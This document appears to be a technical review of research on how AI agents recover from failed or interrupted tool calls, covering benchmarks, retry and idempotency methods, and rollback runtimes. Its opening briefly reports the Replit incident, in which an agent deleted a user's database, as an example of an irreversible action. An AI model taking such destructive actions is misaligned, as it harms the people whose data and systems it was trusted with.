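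In discussing the Replit incident, the paper argues that the harm metric could have given early warning of the agent's behaviour, and it gives database deletion as an example of an irreversible action. But Jason Lemkin got his data back. The harm from a deletion depends on whether somebody can reverse it, and determining that requires testing the recovery path.

Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out repair. Engineers count ease of repair under "maintainability", which the paper excludes along with uptime because both depend on the infrastructure that runs the agent. That is reasonable for a server crash, but less convincing when the agent has charged a customer twice and should issue the refund itself. The paper's research agenda does include checkpoints, rollback and recovery as open questions.

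Even the fault test makes up only one ninth of the overall reliability score. That score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and fault robustness is a third of the robustness score. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide rare but severe harm.

### Starting from a failed attempt

Letta's Recovery-Bench removes the clean start. Its first version uses tasks from Terminal-Bench and works as follows:

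1. A weak model, GPT-4o mini, attempts the tasks in a clean environment.
2. Letta keeps only the attempts that failed.
3. A different model takes over the environment as the first one left it, together with a record of the first model's actions, and tries to complete the task.

In August 2025, Letta tested five models, which averaged 26.3% on the original Terminal-Bench and 11.2% on Recovery-Bench, a relative drop of 57%. The ranking also changed: Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first, with 34.8% from a clean start, to third in recovery, while GPT-5 came first in recovery after scoring only 20.2% from a clean start. o4-mini had the lowest clean-start score but recovered much better than GPT-4.1.

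Letta concludes that recovery is a separate ability from solving problems in a fresh environment. *Recovery-Bench*, the conference paper, draws the same conclusion in its abstract from GPT-5's improvement. Five models are enough to show that a ranking from clean starts can be a poor guide to which model recovers best, but too few to show how the two abilities relate in general.

The choice of tasks may explain part of the drop. The tasks that GPT-4o mini failed are probably harder than the average Terminal-Bench task, and Letta doesn't say that it calculated both averages on the same tasks. Harder tasks could also have changed the ranking even if the models recover equally well.

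Letta's comparison of three starting conditions is less open to this objection. The new agent got the damaged environment alone, with a summary of the earlier actions, or with the full record of them. Scores were highest with the environment alone, lower with the summary, and lowest with the full record. Information about the failed attempt seems to have misled these models rather than helped them, an effect Letta calls "context pollution".

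Recovery-Bench measures whether an agent can finish a task that another agent has botched. It still scores completion of the original task, so an agent could pass while leaving stray files or other damage that the task's tests don't check. Working around the damage may also be a better way to finish than undoing it. All five models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are little evidence of how well current models recover.

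### What the count of 27 covers

The survey *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works (6%). This seems to be the strongest evidence of neglect, but it doesn't mean that 94% of agents are unable to undo their actions. The survey covers work on memory and other state that lasts between tasks, not a sample of all agents. It includes papers on searching documents, handling long texts and the psychology of human memory, many of which had no reason to offer a rollback.

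The researchers added 171 of the works in the collection after searching specifically for rollback, deletion, permissions and related subjects, so it probably contains more work on recovery than an ordinary sample would.

The 27 works also combine three operations. Some revert a fact or other item in the agent's own memory. Others compensate for a task that stopped partway through. The third kind of rollback undoes an effect outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion, and the survey describes it as the rarest and most important. The survey doesn't count the three kinds separately, so an agent that can restore yesterday's version of its notes might count towards the 27 even if it can't refund a charge.

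The exact number is also uncertain. When a second person independently classified 236 of the works, at least one coder marked 19 as including rollback, but both marked only 11. The survey treats 27 as an estimate that could be off by several works. That margin hardly affects its main comparison, since 269 works deal with retrieving stored information.

More seriously, none of the 27 works reports how often recovery succeeded after data was corrupted, how much state was lost, or how much time and computing recovery took. GitLab's Game Days produce such figures, and according to the survey, database engineers already have standard terms for them. The coders seem to have worked from short descriptions, so they could have missed a result deep inside a paper. Still, if even a few of these works had made recovery success a main result, a search focused on the subject should have found it.

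### Fault injection in 2026

The survey's search ended in June 2026 and concentrated on agents with lasting state, so it is a poor guide to fault injection. Researchers built fault injection into at least half a dozen agent benchmarks and testing tools that year. UndoBench, for instance, runs the same tasks with and without a fault. What such a test shows depends on whether the fault occurs before or after the tool acts.

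*ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) injects its faults before the tool runs. It has 6,800 tasks in simulated databases, file systems, search tools and calendars, with limits on an agent's steps and retries. So far it reports results only for three simple scripted programs, none of which uses a language model. All three completed 25% of the 1,000 test tasks. One never recovered from a fault, while the two that could repair their requests had a recovery score of 25%.

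Even more oddly, the recovery score for timeouts rose from 0 to 50.2%, while the share of completed tasks rose only from 49.9% to 50.2%. The paper doesn't define a successful recovery precisely enough to explain this, but a program can evidently improve its recovery score without completing noticeably more tasks. The benchmark's checks can set a minimum number of successful calls, but the paper mentions no maximum, so a duplicate action would count as a failure only if a check of the final state caught it.

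ReliabilityBench uses real language models, though fairly old ones (Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o). Gupta ran 1,280 trials on 20 tasks such as booking flights, scheduling meetings and handling support tickets. With faults in roughly a sixth of tool calls, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%), while one that also reflects on its failures recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). Gupta takes this as a sign that simpler agents recover better, but with so few faults the difference could easily be due to chance.

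Timeouts caused little trouble in these trials. Agents completed 98.75% of tasks when timeouts were the only fault, compared with 93.75% when a service returned errors because they had sent too many requests. Agents sometimes responded to these errors by abandoning the task instead of waiting and trying again.

For faults that a retry can fix, ReliabilityBench returns an error without running the tool, as Rabanser and colleagues do. For other faults, it runs the tool and alters the response, which could leave an agent unsure whether a booking went through. But its test for travel tasks checks only whether the right passenger has a confirmed reservation on the right flight, so an agent that also booked a second flight by mistake would pass. The stricter database comparison in τ-bench would detect the extra booking.

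Altered tool responses seem to cause agents more trouble than plain errors. *AgentCheck* (2026) sits between an agent and its tools and changes what the tools return. The five agents it tested passed about nine in ten trials when a tool call failed outright, but only about half when the tool returned bad data. The same method could test whether an agent repeats a payment when the confirmation is hidden. The payment tool would have to actually run, and the test would have to check for a second charge.

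AgentChaos, by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), interferes with the language model's replies instead of the tools, according to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026). Its developers tried 65 fault settings on five agent systems with four models. In the worst cases, the share of tasks completed at the first attempt fell by about 50 percentage points. The paper reports that the most severe faults were not the most harmful, because empty and cut-off replies spread through a system without raising an alarm. These replies were also the hardest faults to diagnose, and cut-off replies were diagnosed correctly only 4.3% of the time. The results are evidence of how agents cope with a faulty model service, but they don't show what agents do after a lost acknowledgment.

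Test designers also have to decide which faults to inject and how often. Most of these benchmarks use proportions that their designers chose. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) instead bases its faults on incidents from 1,774 software projects that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Some of the faults are permanent, some temporary and some intermittent, so an agent can't rely on retrying. The incidents come from public reports on GitHub, which may overrepresent problems that people notice and bother to report, and would not include a duplicate charge that nobody has spotted. The paper therefore recommends its fault profile as a stress test, not as a way to certify an agent.

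## UndoBench: the same task with and without a fault

Many of these fault tests return an error without running the tool. UndoBench, which Sah and colleagues released in October 2026, also injects errors while a tool is changing something and after it has finished. The benchmark has 36 workflows in eight areas: cloud services, customer records, databases, Git, messaging, payments, file storage and support tickets. The researchers used 14 for development and 10 for validation, and kept 12 for the final test, which produced the results below.

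### Paired runs and two oracles

In each trial, the agent attempts the same task twice, from the same starting state and with the same random seed. One run has no fault and the other has exactly one, which in the main study is a lost acknowledgment.

Two oracles check each run. The final-state oracle inspects the databases, repositories and file stores after the run to check whether the task's goals hold. The effect-history oracle reads a log of every tool call, which records the call's target, whether it changed anything and whether the agent received a confirmation. The log can reveal mistakes that don't show in the final state. For example, an agent that pages an on-call engineer twice may leave the same records as one that pages once.

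Sah and colleagues tested the oracles on 72 constructed cases, six per task, which included duplicated, missing and out-of-order changes. The oracles judged all 72 correctly. However, the scoring software at first wrongly reported that no method ever made each change exactly once, because the program had left a field empty. The researchers had to recalculate that measure from the logs.

### The conditional recovery success rate

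The main study used two small open-weight Llama models, two agent frameworks, three recovery methods and 20 seeds, which makes 12 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 20 = 2,880 pairs. The agents succeeded in

2,406 / 2,880 = 83.54% of the runs without a fault, and

1,124 / 2,880 = 39.03% of the runs with one.

The second figure mixes two kinds of failure, because some agents couldn't do the task in the first place. In one storage task, all 240 fault-free runs failed. The conditional recovery success rate (CRSR) therefore counts only the pairs in which the fault-free run succeeded, and gives the share of them in which the faulted run succeeded too:

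CRSR = 1,124 / 2,406 = 46.72%

Rabanser and colleagues' fault-robustness ratio divides two overall success rates, so a lucky success in one task can cancel out a failed recovery in another. CRSR compares runs of the same task and seed with and without a fault. The match isn't perfect, because companies that host models don't guarantee the same output for the same input. In the later experiments with hosted models, Sah and colleagues found that the prompts in the pairs that counted were identical up to the fault.

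The duplicate-effect rate is the share of all trials in which some change took effect more than once. For each target, the number of duplicates is

max(0, number of times the change took effect − 1).

The duplicate rate is the share of trials with at least one duplicate, so a trial in which the agent charges a customer three times counts once, even though it has two duplicate charges. In the main study, the rate was 53.33% under the simplest recovery method.

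### Retry, keys and verification

That simplest method is naive retry, which repeats a failed call up to three times with a growing pause between attempts.

The second method adds an idempotency key. The runtime calculates the key from the task, the tool's name and the arguments, so an identical repeat carries the same key, even after the agent's program restarts. This works only if the service recognises keys. The method also treats two identical calls within a task as the same operation, which would be wrong for a customer who wants to place the same order twice.

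The main study's third method was EvoUndo-RB1, a restricted version of the researchers' own recovery method. After the main study, they also tested verify-before-retry, in which the runtime looks for the effect before it repeats the call. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, had already described a version of it:

1. Make the call. If the response is a clear success or a clear failure, stop.
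2. If the response is ambiguous, such as a timeout, wait and then run a read-only check for the intended result.
3. If the result is in place, report success. If it is missing, repeat the call with the same key. If the check is inconclusive, wait and check again, up to a fixed limit.

The check has to cover the whole intended result. An invoice row may exist and still lack its amount.

Mansoor and colleagues tested their version on two simulated tasks, with one small Gemini model and 25 runs per setting. In the customer-activation task at the highest fault level, 72% of runs had a duplicate under naive retry, compared with 20% under their version. In a separate comparison, a variant that checked but never retried had duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with 28% for the full method. These are too few runs to show which is better, but every retry is another chance to cause a duplicate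 or hit a new fault.

In UndoBench's main study, the success of a method depended mostly on the service. These six tasks show the range:

| Test task | The service's protection against repeats | CRSR, naive retry | CRSR, idempotency keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag a release in Git | Rejects a second tag with the same name | 100% | 100% |
| Renew a subscription | Accepts keys | 40.0% | 100% |
| Make an international transfer | Accepts keys | 65.0% | 100% |
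| Migrate a database schema | Uniqueness constraint | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Renew a customer's service tier | None | 0% | 0% |
| Page an on-call engineer | None | 0% | 0% |

Across all 12 tasks, naive retry recovered 343 of 802 pairs (42.8%) and keys recovered 429 (53.5%). The two payment tasks and the schema migration accounted for the whole gain. Six tasks use services with no protection against repeats. Both methods scored 0% on five of these, and no agent completed the sixth even without a fault. The headline figure of 46.72% therefore depends heavily on which services the researchers chose. If they had included more payment services like Stripe's, the same agents would have scored higher.

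Sah and colleagues then repeated the experiment with two newer models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Gemini completed 80.69% of the fault-free runs and GLM completed 77.71%, but under naive retry their CRSR was 21.08% and 21.89%. Duplicates occurred in 65.62% of Gemini's trials and 51.25% of GLM's. Keys raised the CRSR of both models to about 33%.

The researchers suspected that keys helped so little because most of the services ignored them, so they made every service remove duplicates. The CRSR then rose to 97.24% (741 of 762 pairs), and no trial had a duplicate. Of the 21 remaining failures, 17 happened because the hosted model returned an error or an invalid response before the agent had called any tool. In the other four, the service suppressed the duplicate correctly, but the model's next tool calls were unusable.

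*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) reports a similar effect on LIMBO, a benchmark of six simulated services. In an experiment with requests that arrived late, letting every service accept keys cut the share of runs with a duplicate from 61% to 9%. The agents in that experiment decided whether to attach a key, and nearly always did.

### When the fault happens

Four of the 12 test tasks can stop partway through a change. Sah and colleagues ran these four with the newer models and injected the fault at three different moments. The table gives the CRSR for each.

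| Method | Before the change | During the change | After the change, before confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.17% | 0% | 43.13% |
| Idempotency keys | 77.42% | 0% | 45.98% |
| EvoUndo-RB1 | 76.68% | 0% | 45.57% |
| Verify-before-retry | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

If the fault comes before the change, there is nothing to repair and a retry is safe. The choice of method hardly matters here. Across all 12 tasks, none of the 3,028 pairs that counted had a duplicate, but more than a fifth still failed. Some of these failures may be due to ordinary variation between two runs, which a second fault-free run of each task would measure.

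When the fault came after the change instead, the CRSR of naive retry across the 12 tasks fell from 78.44% to 21.48%. The two figures cover slightly different sets of pairs, since an agent may succeed without a fault in one experiment and fail in the other. For the 743 pairs that counted in both, the figures were 79.00% and 21.67%, so the timing of the fault explains the gap. A benchmark that returns errors without running the tool tests only the easier case, in which the fault comes before the change.

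A fault during the change was the hardest to recover from. Naive retry, keys and EvoUndo-RB1 never succeeded, and duplicates occurred in more than 80% of their trials. Verify-before-retry recovered 80 of 309 pairs (25.89%), all of them in one cloud task. In that task, the agent was replacing a running service with a new version, and the fault occurred after the new version was in place but before user traffic had moved to it. The check found the new version, so the runtime did not deploy it again, and the agent went on to switch the traffic.

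The same check failed in the other three tasks, which involved Git, storage and a schema migration. In the Git task, a lock file left behind by the interrupted command stopped Git from continuing. In the storage task, the standard check for a file couldn't detect an unfinished upload, so the agent uploaded the file again.

### A migration that stops halfway

In this task the agent must change a database's schema and then record the migration in an audit log. Suppose the database creates the new table but the confirmation is lost. Naive retry sends the same command again. According to SQLite's manual, creating a table that already exists is usually an error unless the command includes `IF NOT EXISTS`, so the database rejects the second attempt.

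This prevents a second table but gives the agent another error. To finish the task, the agent has to work out that "already exists" means the first attempt succeeded, and go on to the audit log. With the Llama models, naive retry recovered 25 of the 48 pairs that counted and keys recovered 35. Verify-before-retry recovered all 48 because it checked the catalogue (the database's list of its tables), found the new table and skipped the repeat.

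None of the methods works if the fault interrupts the creation of the table. Sah and colleagues report that the half-made table didn't match the catalogue, which had not yet recorded the change. Naive retry is designed for a migration that never started, and an idempotency key can return a stored result only if the first call finished. Verify-before-retry checks for a completed change, so the result isn't useful when the table is only partly created. With the newer models, each method recovered 0% of the pairs, and verify-before-retry still repeated an effect in 73 of its 80 trials.

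To recover, the agent would have to remove the partial table and start again, or compare it with the intended one and add what is missing. The idempotent rollback script that Redgate favours for failed MySQL migrations takes the first approach. A database that runs schema changes inside a transaction, as PostgreSQL usually does, would have removed the partial table automatically. Sah and colleagues conclude that seeing the state of a system isn't enough if the agent has no permitted way to repair the system.

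### What a check can't tell the agent

With the Llama models, verify-before-retry recovered every pair that counted after a lost acknowledgment. But in seven of the 12 tasks, including both payments, the runtime had no way to check whether the call had taken effect, and it didn't repeat the call. This was always right because the change had always happened in this experiment. If the request itself had been lost, not repeating it would have let the customer's subscription lapse.

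When the fault came before the change, however, the same method scored 77.34% across the 12 tasks. To score that high, it must have repeated calls in many of the tasks it couldn't check. The two experiments used different models, but the runtime could probably use the error it received to tell which fault had occurred, which a client can't do with a real timeout. LIMBO is a fairer test because its timeouts are identical whether or not the change happened.

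*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) records one decision by the agent after a timeout and scores it against every outcome that fits what the agent saw, to avoid rewarding a lucky guess. The original request may have failed for good, may still be running, or may have succeeded without showing up yet. A retry with neither a valid key nor proof of failure counts as unjustified even if it causes no duplicate, whereas UndoBench's measure of unsafe retries counts only actual duplicates. An agent that doesn't retry doesn't get full marks either, because the work remains undone if the original request failed for good.

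Small changes in wording affected one model's decisions. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the valid key together with an invalid one. The model used the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

Verification fails when the original request is still running. The agent checks, finds nothing and repeats the call, and then both requests take effect. Six of the stronger models in Li's study caused a duplicate in 56% of such cases. Li also proves that better checking cannot solve the problem, because every check gives the same result for a lost request and a late one until the late one takes effect. An agent that always finishes the task after a lost request must at some point repeat the call, so it will also repeat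 the call when a request is late enough. It can be sure of avoiding a duplicate only if it knows the longest possible delay and waits that long, or if the service accepts a key. None of UndoBench's three fault moments covers a late request.

### How much of the result is the model's

UndoBench prescribes how to retry failed calls, so a low score under naive retry partly reflects that policy. In the main study, faulted runs had 56% more tool calls than fault-free runs but only 14% more calls to the model, so the retry policy, rather than the model, probably triggered many of the repeats.

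LIMBO normally lets the model decide whether to retry. After a lost acknowledgment, the six stronger models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, caused a duplicate in only 0.5% of runs because they checked before trying again. Gemini's rate was 14% when Li also counted misleading server errors and half-finished batches, still far below its 65.62% in UndoBench. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ. But when Li ran Gemini on the same tasks with and without automatic retries, the retries raised its duplicate rate from 26% to 49%.

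The instructions in LIMBO helped the models by stating that every action should happen exactly once. Without that instruction, the duplicate rate on faults that a check can resolve rose from 29% to 51% for the weaker models and from 4% to 7% for the stronger ones.

UndoBench therefore gives good evidence that automatic retries are dangerous when services don't remove duplicates. It gives much less evidence about how a capable model would recover if left to decide. Sah and colleagues tested none of the top models of late 2026, while LIMBO included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

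The small number of tasks is another weakness. Running twenty seeds per task makes each task's results more precise, but outcomes vary widely between tasks, so the overall estimates are still imprecise. The 95% interval for Gemini's CRSR under naive retry runs from 2.73% to 43.87%, and GLM's from 0% to 50%. With the two newer models combined, keys beat naive retry by 11.73 percentage points, but the difference was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.0528).

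Even these intervals may be too narrow, because Sah and colleagues calculated them by repeatedly resampling the tasks. Li, who also had 12 task templates, rejected this method since with so few groups it understates uncertainty and fails when an event never occurs. UndoBench also simulates its services, using a local SQLite database, a local Git repository and stand-ins for Stripe and Amazon's cloud, so they lack the traffic and irregular delays of real ones.

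### Harm that isn't a duplicate

Partial failures also happen without fault injection. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs of agents that write code to operate simulated everyday apps. Sometimes a block of code made one change, such as adding a product to a cart, and then crashed on an ordinary bug, so the agent rewrote the block and ran it again. In a sample of 143 such cases, 30 recoveries did harm that remained at the end of the run. After weighting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimate a rate of 24.6% (interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Nearly all the cases came from a shopping app, so the rate may not hold elsewhere.

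Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries duplicated something. Four deleted data, for instance by emptying a cart the user had filled before the run, and six made a wrong new change, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. Across the wider sample, a rule that looked for repeated calls found 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all the harm. An agent can therefore have a low duplicate-effect rate and still do a good deal of damage. UndoBench's final-state oracle could detect some of this damage if the task's goals mention the affected data.

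Trofimov and Novikov also examined keys calculated from the content of a call, as UndoBench's are. In 30 of the recorded runs, such a key would have matched a change that the task required, such as putting a product back into a cart that the agent had just cleared. The service might have ignored the change as a repeat.

### Recovery without undoing

UndoBench tests retrying and checking more than undoing. Sah and colleagues class nine of the 12 test tasks as compensatable, one as reversible and two as irreversible, but none of the methods they compare performs a compensating action.

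UndoBench leaves out checkpoint-restore because an agent can't snapshot a remote cloud or payment service. It leaves out compensation because the agents had only ordinary access and nobody had registered compensating actions in advance. These are fair reasons if every method has to run on every task. But a refund is an ordinary function of a payment service, and a separate comparison on the tasks where compensation is possible could have included it.

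*EvoUndo* (2026), from the same researchers, presents a method for agents that modify their own runtime. The method constructs a way to reverse each modification and checks that the reversal works. The version tested in UndoBench was restricted to a local journal, with no view of the remote service and no compensating actions. It fell back on a limited number of retries and scored about the same as naive retry.

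*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes the kind of method that is missing. Its runtime first retries temporary errors, then prompts the model for an alternative. If both fail, it works back through the log of completed actions and compensates each one, starting with those that depend on others. If a compensation fails, it reports an error.

Checkpoint-restore, the other missing method, returns an agent to an earlier checkpoint, which can make it repeat actions outside the checkpoint. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes this risk and cites a demonstration in which it led to a double payment.

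UndoBench's scoring would need to change before it could measure compensation. Its formula counts a repeat charge as a duplicate even if the agent then refunds it. Li also counts a refunded repeat charge, reasoning that the customer was still charged twice, but separately reports whether any duplicate remains at the end. UndoBench's list of fault moments includes a fault during compensation, but Sah and colleagues have not run it. Such a test would cover cases like Garcia-Molina and Salem's stuck saga, in which the compensating code hits the same bug every time it runs.

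## What an agent runtime needs in order to recover

In UndoBench's main study, the agent loses a confirmation but keeps running. If the runtime itself crashes during a call, it loses everything in memory and has to work out after restarting which actions it had already taken. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu built a runtime with several safeguards for such crashes, then removed some of them to see which failures returned.

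### How the runtime handles one action

Suppose an agent wants to update a support ticket. In Xu's full runtime, the update goes through these steps:

1. **Authorization.** The runtime checks that the agent has valid permission for this action. If not, it sends nothing.
2. **Reservation.** It enters the action in a ledger, a record on disk that survives a crash, and marks it as in flight.
3. **Dispatch.** It sends the request to the target (here, the ticket system) with an idempotency key that it calculates from the action's identifier and content.
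4. **Evidence.** It saves a record of the outcome, sealed so that any later tampering would show.
5. **Completion.** It marks the action as complete in the ledger and links the entry to the evidence.

As in write-ahead logging, the ledger entry comes first, so a crash can't leave a changed ticket with no trace in the ledger.

After a restart, the runtime can safely skip any action marked as complete. For an action still in flight, it looks for saved evidence. If there is none, it queries the target, a step called reconciliation. If the target's records don't show whether the update happened, the runtime leaves the action unresolved. *Agent libOS* (2026), another runtime design, similarly doesn't treat a timeout or a dead process as evidence that nothing happened once a request may have gone out.

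### What fails when a part is missing

Xu injected ten classes of fault, including invalid permissions, crashes at three points in these steps, lost or late responses, repeated requests and failures to save the evidence. Xu recorded 96 model responses to 24 constructed cases and replayed them in every setup, so that differences between model outputs would not affect the comparison. An oracle in the target's database counted the actions that took effect. Xu ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, and the main counts were the same on both. The table gives the counts for one platform.

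| Setup | Result | Full runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Each of three simpler setups, with no ledger of actions, keys or reconciliation | Repeated effects in 117 of 200 crashes and replays | 0 of 200 |
| Full runtime without the ledger | Recovery in 200 of 300 trials, with no repeated effects | 300 of 300 |
| Full runtime without reconciliation | Outcome unknown after all 100 crashes that followed the effect, with no repeated effects | Unknown after 0 of 100 |

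Authorization added the least overhead of any safeguard. The simplest setup carried out all 100 unauthorized actions, while adding a permission check blocked all of them without reducing speed.

The simpler setups didn't repeat every action, and a follow-up experiment with lost and late responses shows why. In that experiment, they repeated all 66 alerts and ticket updates but none of the 34 changes to a case's status. The target accepts a status change only if the case still has the expected earlier status, so it rejected the repeats without needing a key. Repeating a ticket update may also leave the ticket as a single update would. Xu counts operations rather than harm, so the 117 probably include some harmless repeats.

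Without the ledger, a third of the recoveries failed. Xu also reports that all 170 effects in one comparison were "orphaned", meaning the ledger had no final entry for them. This was almost inevitable, because the setup lacked the part that writes those entries. The setup removed four related features at once, so the experiment can't show which of them the failed recoveries needed.

Without reconciliation, the runtime never repeated an action, but after a crash it never found out what had happened. This result is the main evidence for the study's title, and it depends partly on the runtime's rule against resending unfinished actions. Li proves that if a service carries out the request for each key at most once and returns the original result for repeats, a client can resend the request with the same key until it gets an answer, and the action will have happened exactly once. With such a service,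 a key can be enough to finish the action as well as to prevent a duplicate.

Reconciliation still has an advantage over resending, because it can reveal what happened without changing anything. If the crash came before the ticket update and someone has since closed the ticket, resending would make a change that nobody wants any more. A query can also work after an idempotency key has expired, which may happen to Stripe's keys after 24 hours.

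A query can miss a late request, so *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for company agents, requires protection against late effects before anyone reissues an action or compensates for it. Its implementation doesn't yet provide complete crash recovery.

A ledger can keep the runtime from guessing about unresolved actions, but someone still has to decide what to do with them and may guess wrong. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) describes a runtime that by default stops and waits for an operator. If the operator marks the calls interrupted by a crash as abandoned and lets them run again, each one may take effect twice. *Nexus* (2026) reports a crash test in which the runtime held back an uncertain action. There were no duplicates until the caller retried, and the retries caused six.

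### The price of these safeguards

On Windows, Xu's full runtime completed 3.0 operations per second, compared with 20.6 for the simplest setup. On Linux it completed 41.9, compared with 318.8, so its throughput was about one-seventh as high on both platforms. A setup that added only durable permission records and an ordinary log was about half as fast as the simplest one, and it repeated as many actions as the other simple setups.

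On Windows, operations took 91 milliseconds longer in the full runtime than in the simplest setup at the median, and 1.3 seconds longer at the 95th percentile. The trials replayed stored responses instead of waiting for a model, so the relative slowdown would be smaller for a live agent.

When Xu injected failures into the step that saves evidence, 75 of 100 trials ended unresolved. The runtime saves evidence after the target has acted and won't mark an action as complete without it, so a disk error can leave a finished ticket update looking unfinished. In 25 of 200 comparisons under various faults, the simplest setup finished correctly and the full runtime did not, although the target had recorded exactly one effect with both. Xu recommends that designers decide explicitly whether to stop or proceed when evidence can't be saved. Stopping makes sense for a large payment but may be excessive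 for a routine alert.

The study covers one runtime and one small simulated target, both built by Xu. The trials also reuse a few situations many times. The follow-up experiment had 100 trials per setup but only 12 cases. The full runtime repeated fewer effects than the simplest setup in eight of those cases and did equally well in the other four. The runs on the second platform replayed the same inputs, so they aren't an independent replication. Xu has not published the code or data with the paper.

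### Recognising the same action again

After a failure, a live agent's model may word its request differently. Xu's keys depend on the content of the action, so a reworded ticket update would get a new key, and the target could carry out the update again. Xu avoided this problem by replaying fixed responses.

The model could instead name each operation itself and reuse the name when it retries. Trofimov and Novikov tried this with gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model, in 17 recoveries from partial failures. Six of the recoveries did harm without the scheme, five with it, and seven when every change had to go through it. In a variant where the researchers had named the original operations, the software flagged three repeats of finished work as conflicts, and the model chose a new name each time. The pilot is too small to give a rate, but it shows that a model can accidentally defeat the protection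 by renaming an operation.

Stronger models did better in Li's experiments. After a late request, agents reused the original key in 432 retries and caused no duplicates. In another 56 retries, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these led to a duplicate. In two more retries, the agent changed the key, and both caused a duplicate. Li suggests the runtime should fix one key for each intended action and replace any new key the model supplies on a retry.

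### Choosing where to roll back to

A ledger records what the agent did, but it doesn't show which earlier state is safe to return to. *DART* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) describes a scheduling assistant with two subtasks. One checks three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, and the other picks a time and sends the invitations.

Suppose the assistant proposes Tuesday and Wednesday, picks Tuesday and invites all three attendees. The calendar data then turns out to have been out of date. The runtime can restore the state from before the calendar check and rerun that subtask, which now produces only Thursday. The rollback worked mechanically, but the three attendees still have invitations for Tuesday, which is no longer an option.

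DART is a runtime that looks for such conflicts before it rolls anything back. It records what each subtask reads and writes. If a failed subtask p wrote something that a later, committed subtask q has read,

writes(p) ∩ reads(q) ≠ ∅,

DART does not roll back p alone, or roll back past an effect that its designers have ruled out undoing. It returns to the latest saved point of the failed subtask that meets both conditions, which preserves as much work as possible.

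When DART refuses, it falls back on rerunning the whole task, which Yang and colleagues describe as always safe but wasteful. It wouldn't be safe in their own example, because the assistant would send invitations for Thursday while the ones for Tuesday still stood. Someone has to cancel the old invitations, a compensation that DART doesn't perform in this fallback.

The main experiment covered navigation, scheduling and diagnosis tasks in which the agent had already committed work that needed to be preserved. Going back to the start of the failed subtask never led to a completed task. DART completed every task and repeated a median of one or two actions. Rerunning the whole task also succeeded every time, but repeated a median of 16.5 to 29 actions, depending on the task type. In one scheduling case, the agent had already submitted the schedule when the final display failed. DART kept the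 submission and repeated only one action.

The researchers also built a recovery system on LangGraph, a widely used agent framework that can save and restore checkpoints. It failed the scheduling cases with committed work but succeeded in the other three groups, so the danger depends on the task. In a safety audit of 47 recovery decisions, DART allowed 35 rollbacks, none of which broke the audit's rules, and blocked 12 that would have broken them.

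These results depend on people describing each subtask's boundaries, data and effects in advance. DART also starts only after the runtime observes a failure. In the calendar example, someone or something must first notice that the data is out of date.

In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model look for the latest checkpoint at which the cause of the failure isn't yet present. This needs no written boundaries, but their method restores the entire environment. That is possible in a benchmark, but not when an agent has already sent emails to other people.

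### Holding actions back and rewinding the agent

An agent can avoid the invitation problem by sending the invitations last. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) puts transactions around an agent's tool calls. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the bookings immediately, because it can cancel them, but holds the email until the whole transaction can commit. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email. Holding the email applies Gray's 1981 rule about delaying "real" actions.

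In 500 trials where the email should never have gone out, Atomix sent none. A saga-style method sent 400, because it compensates for an action only after it has run. Atomix's protection depends on correct labels, and when the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email as reversible, it sent 300. While Atomix holds an action, the agent gets only a placeholder reply, so this approach doesn't suit actions whose real reply is needed for the next step. Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim that Atomix guarantees an action will take effect exactly once if the runtime crashes.

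When an agent goes wrong while working on files, *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores both the workspace and the agent's context (the text the model works from), and adds a note about what the agent learned from the failed attempt. On 82 engineering tasks, it raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. When it restored the context but left the files as they were, success fell to 43.9%, worse than not rewinding at all. The agent was then working from a description that no longer matched the real files.

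In these tests, the agent learned after each submission which requirement it had failed, but in ordinary work it may get no such signal. AgentRewind also can't undo anything outside the workspace, such as a request to a payment service.

### Model, runtime or tool

Li's study compares three places where developers might try to ensure that each action happens exactly once: the model, the runtime (which Li calls the harness) and the tool's contract. The contract is what the tool guarantees to its callers, such as whether it accepts keys. Where to do this depends on whether an immediate check can reveal what happened.

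| Factor | Share of explained variation in duplicates, if a check can settle the outcome | Share if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 8% |
| Tool's contract | 30% | 81% |
| Type of fault | 18% | 10% |

A model can resolve a lost acknowledgment by checking whether the request took effect, but checking can't resolve a late request or a duplicate delivery. In a duplicate delivery, the network delivers one request twice and the agent sees an ordinary success message, so it has no reason to start a recovery. The six stronger models ended up with a duplicate in 74% of these cases. Only an idempotency key sent with the first attempt can help.

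The percentages depend on which models and tools Li included. In a separate experiment with only strong models, for faults that a check can settle, the model's share fell to 39% and the contract's rose to 42%.

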